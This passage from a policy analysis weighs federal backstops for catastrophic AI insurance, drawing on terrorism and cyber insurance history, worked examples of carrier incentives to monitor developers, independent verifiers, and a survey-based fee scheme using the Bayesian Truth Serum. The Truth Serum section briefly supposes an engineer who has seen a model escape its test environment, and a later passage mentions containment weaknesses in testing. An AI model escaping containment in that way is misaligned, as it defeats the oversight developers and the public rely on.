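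The terrorism scheme shows that a government can add a condition to an existing subsidy. The Treasury began collecting data from insurers every year in 2016, 14 years after the scheme started, and Carpenter and colleagues report response rates of at least 90 percent. But the data collection requires no precautions from insurers' clients, so insurers had little reason to resist it. Security rules that slowed the release of a model would meet far more opposition.

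Expiry dates give a legislature regular chances to tighten the terms. In September 2026, the terrorism scheme was again awaiting renewal by Congress (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). But businesses that rely on the cover have a strong incentive to press for a quick renewal on the old terms.

Supporters' better answer is that, in a layered backstop, carriers and developers must pay before the state does, so they lose money in a disaster whether or not officials have enforced any rule. This works only if they can pay. CSIS describes an industry layer funded by charges after the event, and Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a stock-market sell-off and tighten credit. Developers might then be least able to pay when the charges came due, and the government would be under pressure to waive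 them. Collecting the money in advance would avoid this, though developers would have to set aside capital they would rather spend on computing power.

The reasons for creating a backstop could also weaken its terms. CSIS wants insurance to speed up American adoption of AI, and notes that China already uses government policy on insurance for that purpose. A government in a hurry to attract insurers and reassure developers will be tempted to charge low fees and set few requirements. If joining is voluntary, developers can also reject strict terms and still hope for a rescue. Trout's 2024 plan removes that choice by making both the indemnity and the fees compulsory.

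## The case that there is little monitoring to lose

Both previous arguments assume that insurers with enough of their own money at stake will study their clients and make them safer. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who are professors of insurance law, doubt that this happens often. If they are right, a backstop for AI could drive out private insurers without making developers much less safe, because those insurers would have done little for safety.

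Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers act against moral hazard, but do not think this amounts to regulation. Trout says such sceptics see insurers' efforts as a bandage for a problem insurance created, and grants that they have a point. In the notation used earlier, the care insurers add (r) rarely exceeds the care lost to moral hazard (m). Trout says that Abraham and Schwarcz do not even count deductibles among insurers' tools, since a deductible is just the uninsured part of the loss.

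### Why prevention may not pay for insurers

Competition can make prevention a bad investment for an insurer because policies usually last a year. Suppose an insurer spends $4 million testing a developer's models and finds fixes that cut expected claims by $3 million a year. The work pays for itself in the second year, but only if the developer stays. At renewal, a rival that spent nothing on testing can offer the safer developer a lower premium and take the business, leaving the first insurer $1 million worse off. The developer might also decide it is now safe enough to go without insurance. Trout accepts this argument from Abraham and Schwarcz, and cites research in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses than competing insurers did.

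Liability insurers may also get a better return from spending on lawyers than on engineers. Trout calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and finds it in cyber insurance and in insurance against employees' claims. Insurers have a legal reason to avoid safety work too, because courts can hold them liable for doing serious safety work badly.

Many clients dislike inspection, and they can choose an insurer that asks less of them. *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* (Woods, 2023) gives the example of an underwriter that asks applicants 50 questions and loses business to one that asks 25. The first underwriter cuts its list to match, and the second then drops to 15. Frontier developers would probably resist inspection more than most clients, since a thorough one could expose trade secrets.

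In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, apply these arguments to AI. They expect insurers to set premiums mainly by a company's size and industry, because AI changes too fast for past losses to guide prices and few insurers employ people who can assess a model. Spending on safety would then not lower a developer's premium. They make an exception for frequent, visible risks, such as crashes of self-driving cars. AI's role in other harms may never reach insurers' records. If a criminal uses AI to write malware, for example, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was used.

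### What cyber insurers asked, and what they failed to learn

Schwarcz and Wolff rely mostly on the history of cyber insurance. That market grew for two decades without a dedicated public backstop, so a backstop cannot explain its weak monitoring. This evidence is imperfect because companies may have expected federal help after a national disaster, but nobody expected the government to pay for ordinary data breaches.

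The cyber insurance market grew quickly after California passed the first American law on data breaches in 2002. Companies had to tell people when their personal information was stolen, and some of those people sued. By 2015, according to a Ponemon Institute study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, the average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims records to find out which safeguards worked and reward clients for adopting them, as fire insurers do with sprinklers.

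Insurers mostly sent questionnaires instead. They asked whether a company encrypted its data, updated its software, had a plan for responding to attacks, and used multi-factor authentication. A company could truthfully answer yes to the last question and still have old accounts that needed only a password. Since insurers could not tell good security from bad, most set prices by revenue and industry. Woods cites a survey by RIMS, a professional body for corporate risk managers, in which 59 percent of respondents said their cyber policies required no safeguards beyond those they already had, though insurers may have asked for more from up to 41 percent.

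Insurers also learned little from the claims they paid. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that the lawyers insurers supply after a breach sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. Schneier and Wolff (2024), in *Building a Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Harder Than It Sounds*, add that lawyers often claim legal privilege over findings about the breach, which keeps them from insurers and regulators. Some companies never write the findings down. Insurers supplied the lawyers to limit lawsuits, but in doing so they lost the evidence they needed to set better conditions.

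### Ransomware and the improvements that followed

Insurers' ignorance cost them money in 2019 and 2020, when ransomware claims rose sharply and unexpectedly. Premiums doubled or tripled for many clients. Trout blames the Covid-19 pandemic, which moved office workers onto poorly protected home connections, and argues that insurers had otherwise priced cyber risk well. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion, they paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims. But if Trout is right about the pandemic, that shows only that insurers could predict their total losses in normal years, not that they knew which clients were careless.

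The losses did lead insurers to demand better security from clients. Some insurers had paid out at least as much in claims as they collected in premiums, and the worst hit cut their cyber business or left the market. Woods writes that with fewer competitors, the remaining insurers could make multi-factor authentication a condition of renewal. Trout reports that insurers now also agree on requiring endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an intrusion) and that they scan clients' systems continuously. Two consortia, PERILS and CyberAcuView, have begun to pool loss data. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to build a shared incident database on CyberAcuView's model.

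These gains are real, but they came late and their effect on security is uncertain. Trout himself cites a 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, who found that new data tools had barely changed how cyber insurers behaved. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers still often lack good evidence about which of the safeguards they require work best.

Recent figures show that cyber insurance can still do well. American cyber insurers collected about $9.46 billion in premiums in 2025, up 3.5 percent from 2024 (Hinton 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). Claims against domestic insurers rose 20 percent to 56,323. Insurers paid out 53 percent of premiums, up from 48.7 percent the year before but still within the 40 to 60 percent that Trout describes as a typical target. The number of policies grew by 33 percent, so claims per policy fell by roughly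 a tenth. Better security might explain that fall, but so might a larger share of small clients.

Prices fell for eight quarters in a row up to early 2026, even as claims rose. Woods had warned in January 2023 that competition was returning and that insurers would again ask less of their clients. The price cuts fit that warning, but they do not show whether insurers have relaxed their security requirements.

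### The debate over a federal cyber backstop

For more than a decade, policymakers and insurers have discussed having the federal government pay for the worst cyberattacks. Insurers fear an attack on software that most of their clients share. Woods reported that carriers passed about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, and that four firms made up 80 percent of that market. Without federal help, carriers protected themselves by excluding some losses from coverage. In August 2022, the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its underwriters to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function.

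The US Treasury asked for comments on a possible backstop that year, and the Biden administration ordered further study in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy. RIMS, whose members wanted more cover at a reasonable price, called for a backstop that served every part of the economy. Lloyd's wanted one limited to attacks on infrastructure and attacks by states. Woods suspects that Lloyd's feared public money would crowd out its Central Fund, a private reserve that its insurers can draw on after a catastrophe.

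Woods, who also works for the cyber insurer Coalition, opposed a cyber backstop. Terrorism exclusions had stopped construction projects after 2001, but Woods argued that retailers would not shut their websites for lack of cyber cover. A backstop would also let insurers offer more cover, and Woods thought the extra competition would weaken their security requirements further. This differs from the displacement argument because insurers would require less of clients who had more choice, even if the insurers' own stake in each policy stayed the same.

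Schneier and Wolff were more open to a backstop, partly because they assumed the government would pay anyway if, say, the national electricity grid failed. They thought any advance promise to pay should probably come with security requirements, to limit moral hazard. But officials knew no better than insurers which requirements worked, so Schneier and Wolff wanted data on incidents first. They also doubted that a law could define in advance which attacks would qualify, because investigators often cannot establish who carried out an attack, why, or how much damage it did.

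Others wanted Congress to act sooner. A group of business executives proposed a scheme modelled on Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, in BENS's *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop* (2024). The broker Marsh McLennan and the insurer Zurich also called for a public-private partnership, as Lawfare reported after a faulty CrowdStrike software update disrupted businesses worldwide in July 2024. CyberScoop's *Federal cyber insurance backstop should be tied to expiring terrorism insurance law* describes a proposal by Nick Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, to add cyber reinsurance to the US terrorism insurance scheme when Congress next renewed it. The government would share losses above a threshold, up to a cap, and recover its money afterwards through a charge on insurers. In return, insurers would have to share anonymised data on incidents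 and on the victims' safeguards. His backstop would therefore have produced some of the information that insurers had failed to gather without one.

The Senate moved ahead with renewing the federal terrorism insurance backstop without resolving the cyber question. *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren supported the renewal in committee but listed cyber risk among the remaining gaps. The full Senate passed the bill on September 28, 2026, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026).

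Private insurers have begun to cover some of what they used to exclude. Lloyd's had told the government that private companies had "little to no appetite" for covering state-backed attacks. By July 2026, Antares, an insurer in the Lloyd's market, was backing a policy that expressly covers American infrastructure operators against cyber war (Recamara, 2026, *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*). A broad federal backstop might have discouraged that product. But if the reinsurer Swiss Re is right that the very largest losses exceed private capacity by definition (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*), the backstop would not have replaced any private cover for those losses.

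### Trout's replies to the sceptics

Trout agrees that AI insurers may struggle to judge how careful each client is, but replies that even crude premiums based on size and deployment would slow the industry down. Slowing it down would be useful if, as Trout believes, competition is pushing developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society.

How much a premium restrains a developer depends on how large it is. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the policy limit, or at most $1.5 million for $300 million of cover. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent for catastrophic AI risks, or $18 million to $30 million for the same cover. Even $30 million is small for a company that spends billions on computing power. A premium based on deployment would also not reflect the danger from a powerful model that a developer tests or uses internally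 but does not release.

Trout's stronger reply is that cyber insurance is the wrong comparison for catastrophic AI risk. Most cyber insurers sell many fairly small policies and can learn about the risk from claims. An insurer that covered a few developers for billions of dollars each could not wait for claims. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million already get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. The studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites offer some evidence too. In those studies, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful or helped only a little, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm.

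Abraham and Schwarcz themselves accept that insurers serving a narrow industry can be good at reducing losses, and Trout points to the engineers whom nuclear insurers employ to inspect power plants. A mutual for frontier developers would be similarly specialised. If it were the only insurer of its kind, it would also have no rivals who could copy its safety research.

But a single mutual that insured every frontier developer could have its own reason to hold safety back. Under negligence law, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry, so research that raised the normal standard could make all the mutual's members easier to sue. Under the no-fault liability that Trout proposes, the mutual could save money only by preventing harm. Trout cites the American workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, which clearly assigned liability for workplace injuries to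 employers. Insurers then sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though other changes in industry may have contributed.

Trout's replies therefore depend on an insurer that does not yet exist and on liability rules that legislators have not passed. They are a good answer to the claim that insurers can never monitor AI developers well, but they give little reason to think that the general insurers now selling AI cover would do so, with or without a backstop.

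### Verifiers with no money at stake

If insurers will not check developers, someone else could. CSIS proposes licensed private checkers, known as independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which the government sets safety goals and developers choose whether to have their systems checked. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would instead require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by comparing AI with aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where the maker does not have the final say on whether its work passes.

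States have also begun to try the idea. Weil reports that a 2026 Connecticut law allows officials to approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme, and that the verifiers' certificates will help developers in court but not fully protect them from lawsuits. A California bill that offered developers a legal shield failed the same year.

Weil objects that a verifier loses no money when it approves a dangerous system. Developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, so a lenient one would win more business. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities chose which agencies rated those securities. Officials could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but to spot the leniency they would need much of the expertise the scheme was meant to supply. This is another reason Weil prefers compulsory insurance, under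 which carriers with money at stake could hire the same specialists.

The record of cyber insurance weakens this contrast, because competition pushed cyber insurers to ask fewer questions even though they had money at stake. For extreme catastrophes, as Weil concedes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. A public backstop would put an insurer in much the same position for every loss above its own share. Compulsory verification might then work as well as insurers' monitoring for those losses, provided officials could keep the verifiers honest.

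Verifiers could also show insurers how clients use and control AI, which CSIS says insurers cannot now see. Insurers could then price by risk without inspecting every client themselves. A backstop would endanger less of the market's expertise in that case, because verifiers would hold much of it.

### What a backstop could still displace

If insurers set premiums only by size and industry, the government could do the same. A public fee based on a developer's revenue or deployment would restrain activity about as well as a private premium of the same size. A free backstop would be worse, because developers would not pay even that crude charge for the losses it covered. So the sceptics' case supports charging for a backstop, but gives less reason to insist that private insurers set the price.

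The sceptics' argument is less reassuring about moral hazard, because a backstop could seriously harm safety even if there were almost no monitoring to lose. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the moral hazard from insurance reduces a developer's care by three units, while the insurer's efforts raise it by one. A backstop that ended those efforts would reduce care by only one more unit. If the backstop also protected the developer from losses it now fears, and so doubled the moral hazard to six units, care would fall by another three.

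Cyber insurers also did some of their most useful work after heavy losses of their own. Ransomware losses led them to require multi-factor authentication, and they might not have done so if a backstop had absorbed those losses. But the losses came from many ordinary claims, and a backstop reserved for rare catastrophes would have left most of them with insurers. A backstop is more likely to weaken insurers' incentive to monitor if it starts paying at a level low enough to cover frequent AI failures, or if it adds up many small claims and covers the total.

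The sceptics' argument is an equal problem for people who want a backstop to bring in monitoring. More insurers would make more money available to victims, but they might monitor developers only by sending more questionnaires. Schwarcz and Wolff want the government itself to require incident reports, audits and tests, and they warn against waiting for insurers to do so. Congress did not pass a broad law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute much of that delay to officials' belief that insurers would collect the data.

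## How much of the loss insurers must keep for monitoring to pay

An insurer that monitors a developer pays the full cost but saves only on losses under its own policy. It therefore has a financial reason to monitor when doing so reduces its own expected losses by more than the monitoring costs. A backstop affects this incentive by changing how much of a disaster the insurer would pay for.

Write S for the carrier's share of the loss in dollars, d for the amount by which monitoring lowers the disaster's yearly probability, and k for the yearly cost of monitoring. Monitoring pays if

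d × S > k,

so the carrier must keep a share larger than k ÷ d.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an AI disaster that would cost $10 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and monitoring cuts that chance to 0.6 percent. This saves an average of $40 million a year, but the insurer's share of that saving depends on how much of the loss it has agreed to pay.

| What the carrier bears | Its share of the loss | Its yearly gain from monitoring | If monitoring costs $5 million | If monitoring costs $20 million |
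|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $10 billion | $40 million | Worth it | Worth it |
| $500 million plus 20 percent of the rest, with a backstop | $2.4 billion | $9.6 million | Worth it | Not worth it |
| A policy that stops at $300 million, with no backstop | $300 million | $1.2 million | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The backstop's effect on monitoring depends on what carriers would have sold without it, so people who accept every number in the table could still disagree about the backstop. If monitoring costs $20 million, the backstop crowds it out when the carrier would otherwise have borne the whole loss. But the backstop crowds in monitoring that costs $5 million if the carrier would otherwise have sold the $300 million policy. That policy is the more realistic alternative for now, since CSIS says OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about that amount.

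The carrier must keep more than $5 billion of the loss to justify the $20 million programme, and more than $1.25 billion to justify the $5 million one. It can also spread the cost of monitoring across several developers. If a team of testers costs $20 million a year and serves four developers, the cost is $5 million for each. A specialist insurer or a mutual might therefore find monitoring worthwhile when a general insurer with one AI client would not.

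### Precautions that limit the damage

Some precautions make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. A developer might build a way to shut down a faulty model for all its customers within minutes. Suppose this cuts the loss from $10 billion to $3 billion, while the yearly chance stays at 1 percent. An insurer that bore the whole loss would save $70 million a year on average. With the backstop in the table, the insurer's share would fall from $2.4 billion to $1 billion, saving it $14 million a year on average.

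If the state instead paid everything above $500 million, the shutdown system would save the carrier nothing, because the carrier would owe $500 million either way. It would still gain $2 million a year from the monitoring that makes the disaster less likely. A backstop with a retention but no coinsurance therefore gives carriers a weak reason to prevent disasters and no reason to limit the damage. This is a serious gap for AI because the damage from a faulty model depends partly on how quickly the developer reacts.

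### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the carrier cares only about its average loss. It also assumes that the developer fixes the faults the carrier finds, that courts would hold the developer liable, and that no rival takes the client before the carrier has recovered its costs. If any of the last three assumptions fails, monitoring is worth less to the carrier under every contract in the table.

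Savings on ordinary claims strengthen the carrier's incentive to monitor. If the $20 million programme also saved the carrier $12 million a year on small claims, a carrier behind the backstop would gain $21.6 million in all and would have reason to pay for it. Weil's argument that the same precautions prevent small and large failures matters here because it implies that a programme aimed at large losses would also reduce small claims.

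A carrier's wealth also limits its gain from monitoring. A carrier with $4 billion cannot pay a $10 billion loss, so it gains at most about $16 million, even if its contract covers the whole loss. The top row of the table describes an insurer or pool large enough to pay in full.

Trout suggests a different limit, arguing in a 2025 discussion of liability caps that the safety efforts of insurers and their clients are "likely inelastic beyond a certain damage level", meaning that they stop rising as the possible loss grows. One reason is that insurers want to survive, and regulators step in as an insurer's capital runs down, well before bankruptcy. Suppose that paying $2.4 billion would also cost the carrier future business worth $3 billion to its owners. Monitoring would then be worth 0.4 percent of $5.4 billion, or $21.6 million, and the carrier would pay for the $20 million programme despite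 the backstop.

If Trout is right, a backstop does little harm to monitoring when it starts above the level of losses at which carriers already fear for their survival. Nobody has measured that level for AI, and it would differ between a small specialist and a global insurer. If the state pays everything above an amount the carrier can easily afford, fear of ruin gives the carrier no reason to limit the damage.

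The most doubtful assumption is that the carrier knows the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report no consensus on how to model the risks of advanced AI. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can list the ways a system might fail and estimate the probability of each. General-purpose AI is used in settings too varied for that. A carrier knows it is spending the $20 million but can only guess at the 0.4 percentage points, so it will probably spend less than the table implies.

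### Retention and coinsurance

A legislature can raise the carrier's share directly by increasing the retention or the coinsurance rate. For the $20 million monitoring programme to pay for itself, the retention would have to rise from $500 million to $3.75 billion if coinsurance stayed at 20 percent, or coinsurance would have to rise to about 47 percent if the retention stayed at $500 million. Either change would leave the carrier owing $5 billion after a disaster.

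Few carriers would accept that. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects the supply of catastrophic AI cover to fail if the law requires much more than $500 million. Even the 20 percent coinsurance in the example exposes the carrier to $2.4 billion, so a real scheme would probably need a lower rate or a cap. Coinsurance of 8 percent would be enough to justify the $5 million programme but would still leave the carrier owing $1.26 billion. Retention and coinsurance can therefore protect cheap monitoring more easily than expensive monitoring. If a legislature sets them high enough to protect expensive monitoring, it may lose the carriers the backstop was meant to attract.

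The insurer must also keep its share rather than reinsure it, because reinsurance passes most of the incentive to monitor to the reinsurer. Large technology companies can avoid outside insurers by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects the largest AI companies to do this if a law requiring insurance allows it, and would not let captives satisfy the requirement. A captive puts the developer's own money at risk, which discourages carelessness, but it adds no independent check.

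Unlike a higher retention, coinsurance still rewards the insurer for limiting the damage after the loss has passed the retention.

### A charge that changes with the risk

The state could restore the incentive by charging the carrier for the backstop according to risk. In the example, the state's share of the disaster is $7.6 billion. A fair yearly charge, equal to the state's expected loss, would be $76 million without monitoring and $45.6 million with it. Monitoring would then save the carrier $30.4 million on the charge and $9.6 million on its own share, for the full $40 million. The precaution that limits the damage would save it $56 million on the charge and $14 million on its own share, for the full $70 million.

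Officials would not have to measure the improvement exactly, because the $20 million programme is worthwhile if the charge falls by at least $10.4 million, about a third of the fair reduction. The government could also make the backstop cheaper by taking a flat $40 million off every charge. The carrier would then pay $36 million without monitoring and $5.6 million with it, so the difference would still be $30.4 million. A subsidy of this kind is the most promising way to attract carriers and keep them monitoring, since it lowers the price of cover without reducing the reward for safety, as long as the discount does not depend on the risk.

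A flat charge, by contrast, leaves the carrier's gain at $9.6 million however high the government sets it. According to Trout, the United States once charged nuclear plants for public indemnity at a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output. Operators could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more carefully. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund raises most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout expects such national funds to create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

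A risk-based charge needs a measure of risk that responds to what a developer does, and such a measure is hard to find. One method that Jackson and colleagues examine, the Bayesian network, breaks a disaster into linked steps and gives each a probability that depends on the steps before it. Analysts can revise the estimate after a red-team exercise or an incident, as such a charge requires. But they must first get reliable probabilities from experts, which Jackson and colleagues list among the method's main difficulties.

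A simpler option is to give a fixed discount for a safeguard that has passed an independent test. A discount of $12 million for proven containment would be enough to justify the $20 million programme, and officials would not need to know whether the chance of disaster was 1 percent or 3 percent. However, carriers would concentrate on the listed safeguards, and officials would have to keep the list up to date.

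### Recoupment

With recoupment, the government doesn't need to estimate risk in advance, because it recovers what it actually paid. The effect on monitoring depends on who repays the money. If the government spreads a surcharge over every business that buys insurance, including careful ones, the developer's carrier loses almost nothing extra and its gain stays near $9.6 million.

A surcharge on frontier developers alone would do more. A developer with a quarter of the industry's business would repay $1.9 billion of the state's $7.6 billion, so if closer monitoring cut the chance of disaster, the developer would save an expected $7.6 million a year. It could use that money to pay its carrier for the monitoring. Together, the developer and the carrier would gain $17.2 million, which is less than the $20 million the monitoring would cost.

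If the carrier had to repay the whole amount, recoupment would be equivalent to the post-disaster loan that Jaffee and Russell prefer. The carrier's gain from monitoring would return to nearly $40 million, provided it expected to survive long enough to repay and did not expect Congress to forgive the debt. It would also again face most of the worst-case loss that had kept it out of the market, though the loan would spare it from finding $10 billion at once.

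### Duties to inspect and to share data

A law could require carriers to inspect developers as a condition of the backstop. A carrier would then pay for an inspection even if it cost more than it saved the carrier. But the requirement would not increase the carrier's gain from a good inspection, so the carrier would look for the cheapest one that satisfied the rule. Officials would have to judge the quality of the inspections, as they would with licensed verifiers.

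Requiring developers to open their systems to inspection may work better, because it lowers the cost of monitoring. CSIS describes a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year, repeat the check every six months, and give the verifier unredacted documents. If the law also let carriers read the verifier's findings, monitoring a developer might cost a carrier $8 million instead of $20 million. Monitoring would then pay, because the carrier would gain $9.6 million from it even with the backstop.

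Shared data can make monitoring cheaper and more effective. CSIS recommends copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of near-miss reports every year because the system removes their names and gives them limited protection from enforcement. CSIS would make reporting compulsory for severe AI incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

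Reports of near misses are especially useful where disasters are rare. Suppose reports from several developers showed a common weakness in how they contain models during testing. A carrier that knew to check for this weakness might cut the yearly chance of disaster by 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.4, which would raise its gain with the backstop in place to $14.4 million. As with safety research, no carrier has much reason to collect these reports on its own, so the market is unlikely to supply them without a legal duty to report.

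The state can also require insurers to report data, as the US Treasury does every year for terrorism insurance (Federal Insurance Office, *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). Figures on premiums and policy limits would help officials set the charge and the retention, but would do little to help an insurer judge a particular developer.

### Expiry dates and rising retentions

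A backstop's expiry date affects monitoring before it arrives, because an insurer deciding whether to train specialists will consider how much it might lose in later years. If it expects to bear the whole $10 billion once the backstop ends, the yearly value of monitoring will rise from $9.6 million to $40 million, and the insurer has reason to train specialists early. But if it expects to reduce its coverage to a $300 million policy, the value will fall to $1.2 million, and the expiry date will discourage that training, contrary to its purpose.

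A rising retention is less abrupt than an expiry date. With 20 percent coinsurance, raising the retention from $500 million to $2 billion over ten years would increase the carrier's yearly gain from $9.6 million to $14.4 million. Congress has used both for terrorism insurance. BENS's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop* (2024) notes that Congress has renewed the supposedly temporary scheme four times while raising the minimum loss that triggers federal payment. For AI, a fixed timetable could be much too fast or much too slow, since neither the size of possible losses nor the supply of private capital is likely to follow it. A legislature could instead raise the retention whenever carriers showed that they could sell more cover, but carriers that wanted to keep the subsidy would then have a reason to sell less than they could.

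### Trout's plan to insure developers directly

All of these terms are meant to give an insurer a reason to care about losses that the state will pay. Trout's 2024 plan would leave out the insurer. The government would indemnify AI developers directly and charge them for the risk they create, which is meant to give them a reason to reduce it.

The scheme would be compulsory for any developer that trained a model above a set level of "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The developer would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, surveyed perhaps every year, would estimate how likely each kind was. The fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey.

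If the state bore the entire $10 billion loss in the example, a fair yearly fee would be $100 million, falling to $60 million once the developer adopted the safeguards. The developer would have reason to spend up to $40 million on them even if no insurer were involved. The fee can also reflect disasters too large for any insurer to cover, because the government collects it in advance.

This replaces monitoring with fees, which developers would try to lower by looking for their own weaknesses. They would also learn from the survey questions which disasters most worried the government. Trout argues that this would cost less than government inspections, and that developers could reveal how dangerous they thought a model was without handing over its secrets. But an expert who answers a survey cannot enter a laboratory, order a repair or investigate a claim. Trout does not intend the plan to replace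 regulation entirely, so those jobs would presumably fall to regulators.

Private capital would no longer cover the risks the state took over, and insurers would probably lose their expertise in those risks too. Trout suggests that insurers could take part in the survey, but an insurer that had never covered a frontier developer would have little private knowledge to contribute.

The plan also leaves unclear how far a developer could lower its own fee. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute and suggests, for example, asking experts how likely a given disaster is from "an AI trained on compute x". Under that approach, two developers using the same compute would pay the same fee, even if one had much better safeguards. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees for a similar fault. Elsewhere the plan refers to individualised fees, which would reward the safer company. To set those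 fees, the survey would have to cover named developers, and the experts would need to know how each one protected its models.

### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Paying experts for accurate forecasts usually means waiting to see what happens. That is impractical for a disaster that may be decades away, and it can distort the answers. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports strong evidence that forecasters misreport their expectations when the payment scheme gives them reason to. Catastrophes can also prevent payment. In an example from Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a company at risk of bankruptcy will pay a forecaster only if it survives, so the forecaster does best to report no risk at all.

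Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004 as a way to pay people at once, by comparing their answers with one another. Each expert chooses one of several answers, such as a range of probabilities, and also predicts what share of the other experts will choose each answer. The score for the chosen answer is

ln (share who chose it ÷ average predicted share),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is geometric. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that 50 percent of people choose when the predicted share was 25 percent. It earns ln 2, or about 0.69. Had the two figures been the other way round, it would have earned −0.69. Experts earn a further score for predicting the shares accurately.

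Honest answers should earn the most because people treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think. An engineer who has seen a model escape its test environment will probably rate the danger as high and suspect that other engineers have seen similar failures. Experts who have seen no such failures will expect fewer people to choose "high". The engineer therefore expects "high" to be chosen more often than the experts predict on average, and expects to earn the most by choosing it. This reasoning holds only if the engineer expects most of the others to be honest.

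### Whether the survey could set a fair fee

The method assumes that respondents care about their score and not about how anyone uses their answers. Developers would care a great deal about how the answers were used, because the answers would set their fees. In a survey that averaged 100 answers, one respondent who reported zero instead of 1 percent would lower the average by 0.01 percentage points, which would cut the fee for a $10 billion disaster by $1 million.

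Trout recognises the problem and suggests making the rewards for honesty large enough to outweigh it, but this could put the independent experts at risk of losing money. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains that in the standard version, the scores add up to zero when both parts have equal weight, so some respondents gain what others lose. If the stakes were the same for everyone, an academic could lose as much as a developer unless the government added its own money.

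Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Developers could still agree to understate the danger so that they all pay less, but Trout expects each to be tempted to break the agreement to raise its competitors' fees. That temptation protects against understatement, but a company that gains when its rivals pay more also has a reason to exaggerate their risks.

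Collusion is a danger in practice as well as in theory. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues with a simpler, related method, in which online workers soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better. Workers paid a flat fee were more truthful. The experiment made coordination unusually easy because it had many rounds and only two possible answers. But there are few frontier developers, and they would face one another in every survey. Trout would impose heavy fines for collusion, reward whistleblowers, and make sure independent experts greatly outnumbered developers.

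That last safeguard means that most respondents would lack the private information the plan is meant to draw out of developers. The plan would also need many respondents. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) shows, for a related method, that when experts start from different assumptions, honesty can be close to the best strategy if the pool is large and representative. For the Bayesian Truth Serum, the number needed depends on the experts' prior beliefs, which the organisers don't know. Thousands of people may have informed views about AI risk in general, but very few outside a company know how well it contains an unreleased model.

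Fixed answer choices would also make the fee less responsive to safeguards. If one choice covered every probability from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, an expert would give the same answer before and after the safeguards in the example, and the developer would not receive its $40 million reduction. Narrower ranges would help but would leave fewer respondents in each. Coarse answers can also undermine the incentive to answer honestly. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, studied several related methods with only two possible answers. Most of the equilibria that earlier theory had identified no longer held once respondents knew more than the answers could express.

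There is little evidence from real use of these methods. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them and concluded that policymakers should not yet rely on them. Most experiments with the Bayesian Truth Serum simply told participants that honesty would earn them more. This made answers more accurate, but developers with millions of dollars at stake would want to check the claim. In one experiment that Lehmann considers better evidence, Weaver and Prelec gave participants no such assurance but showed them their scores as they went along. Participants gradually stopped claiming to recognise names that the researchers had made up. But recognising a name is much simpler than estimating the chance of an AI disaster.

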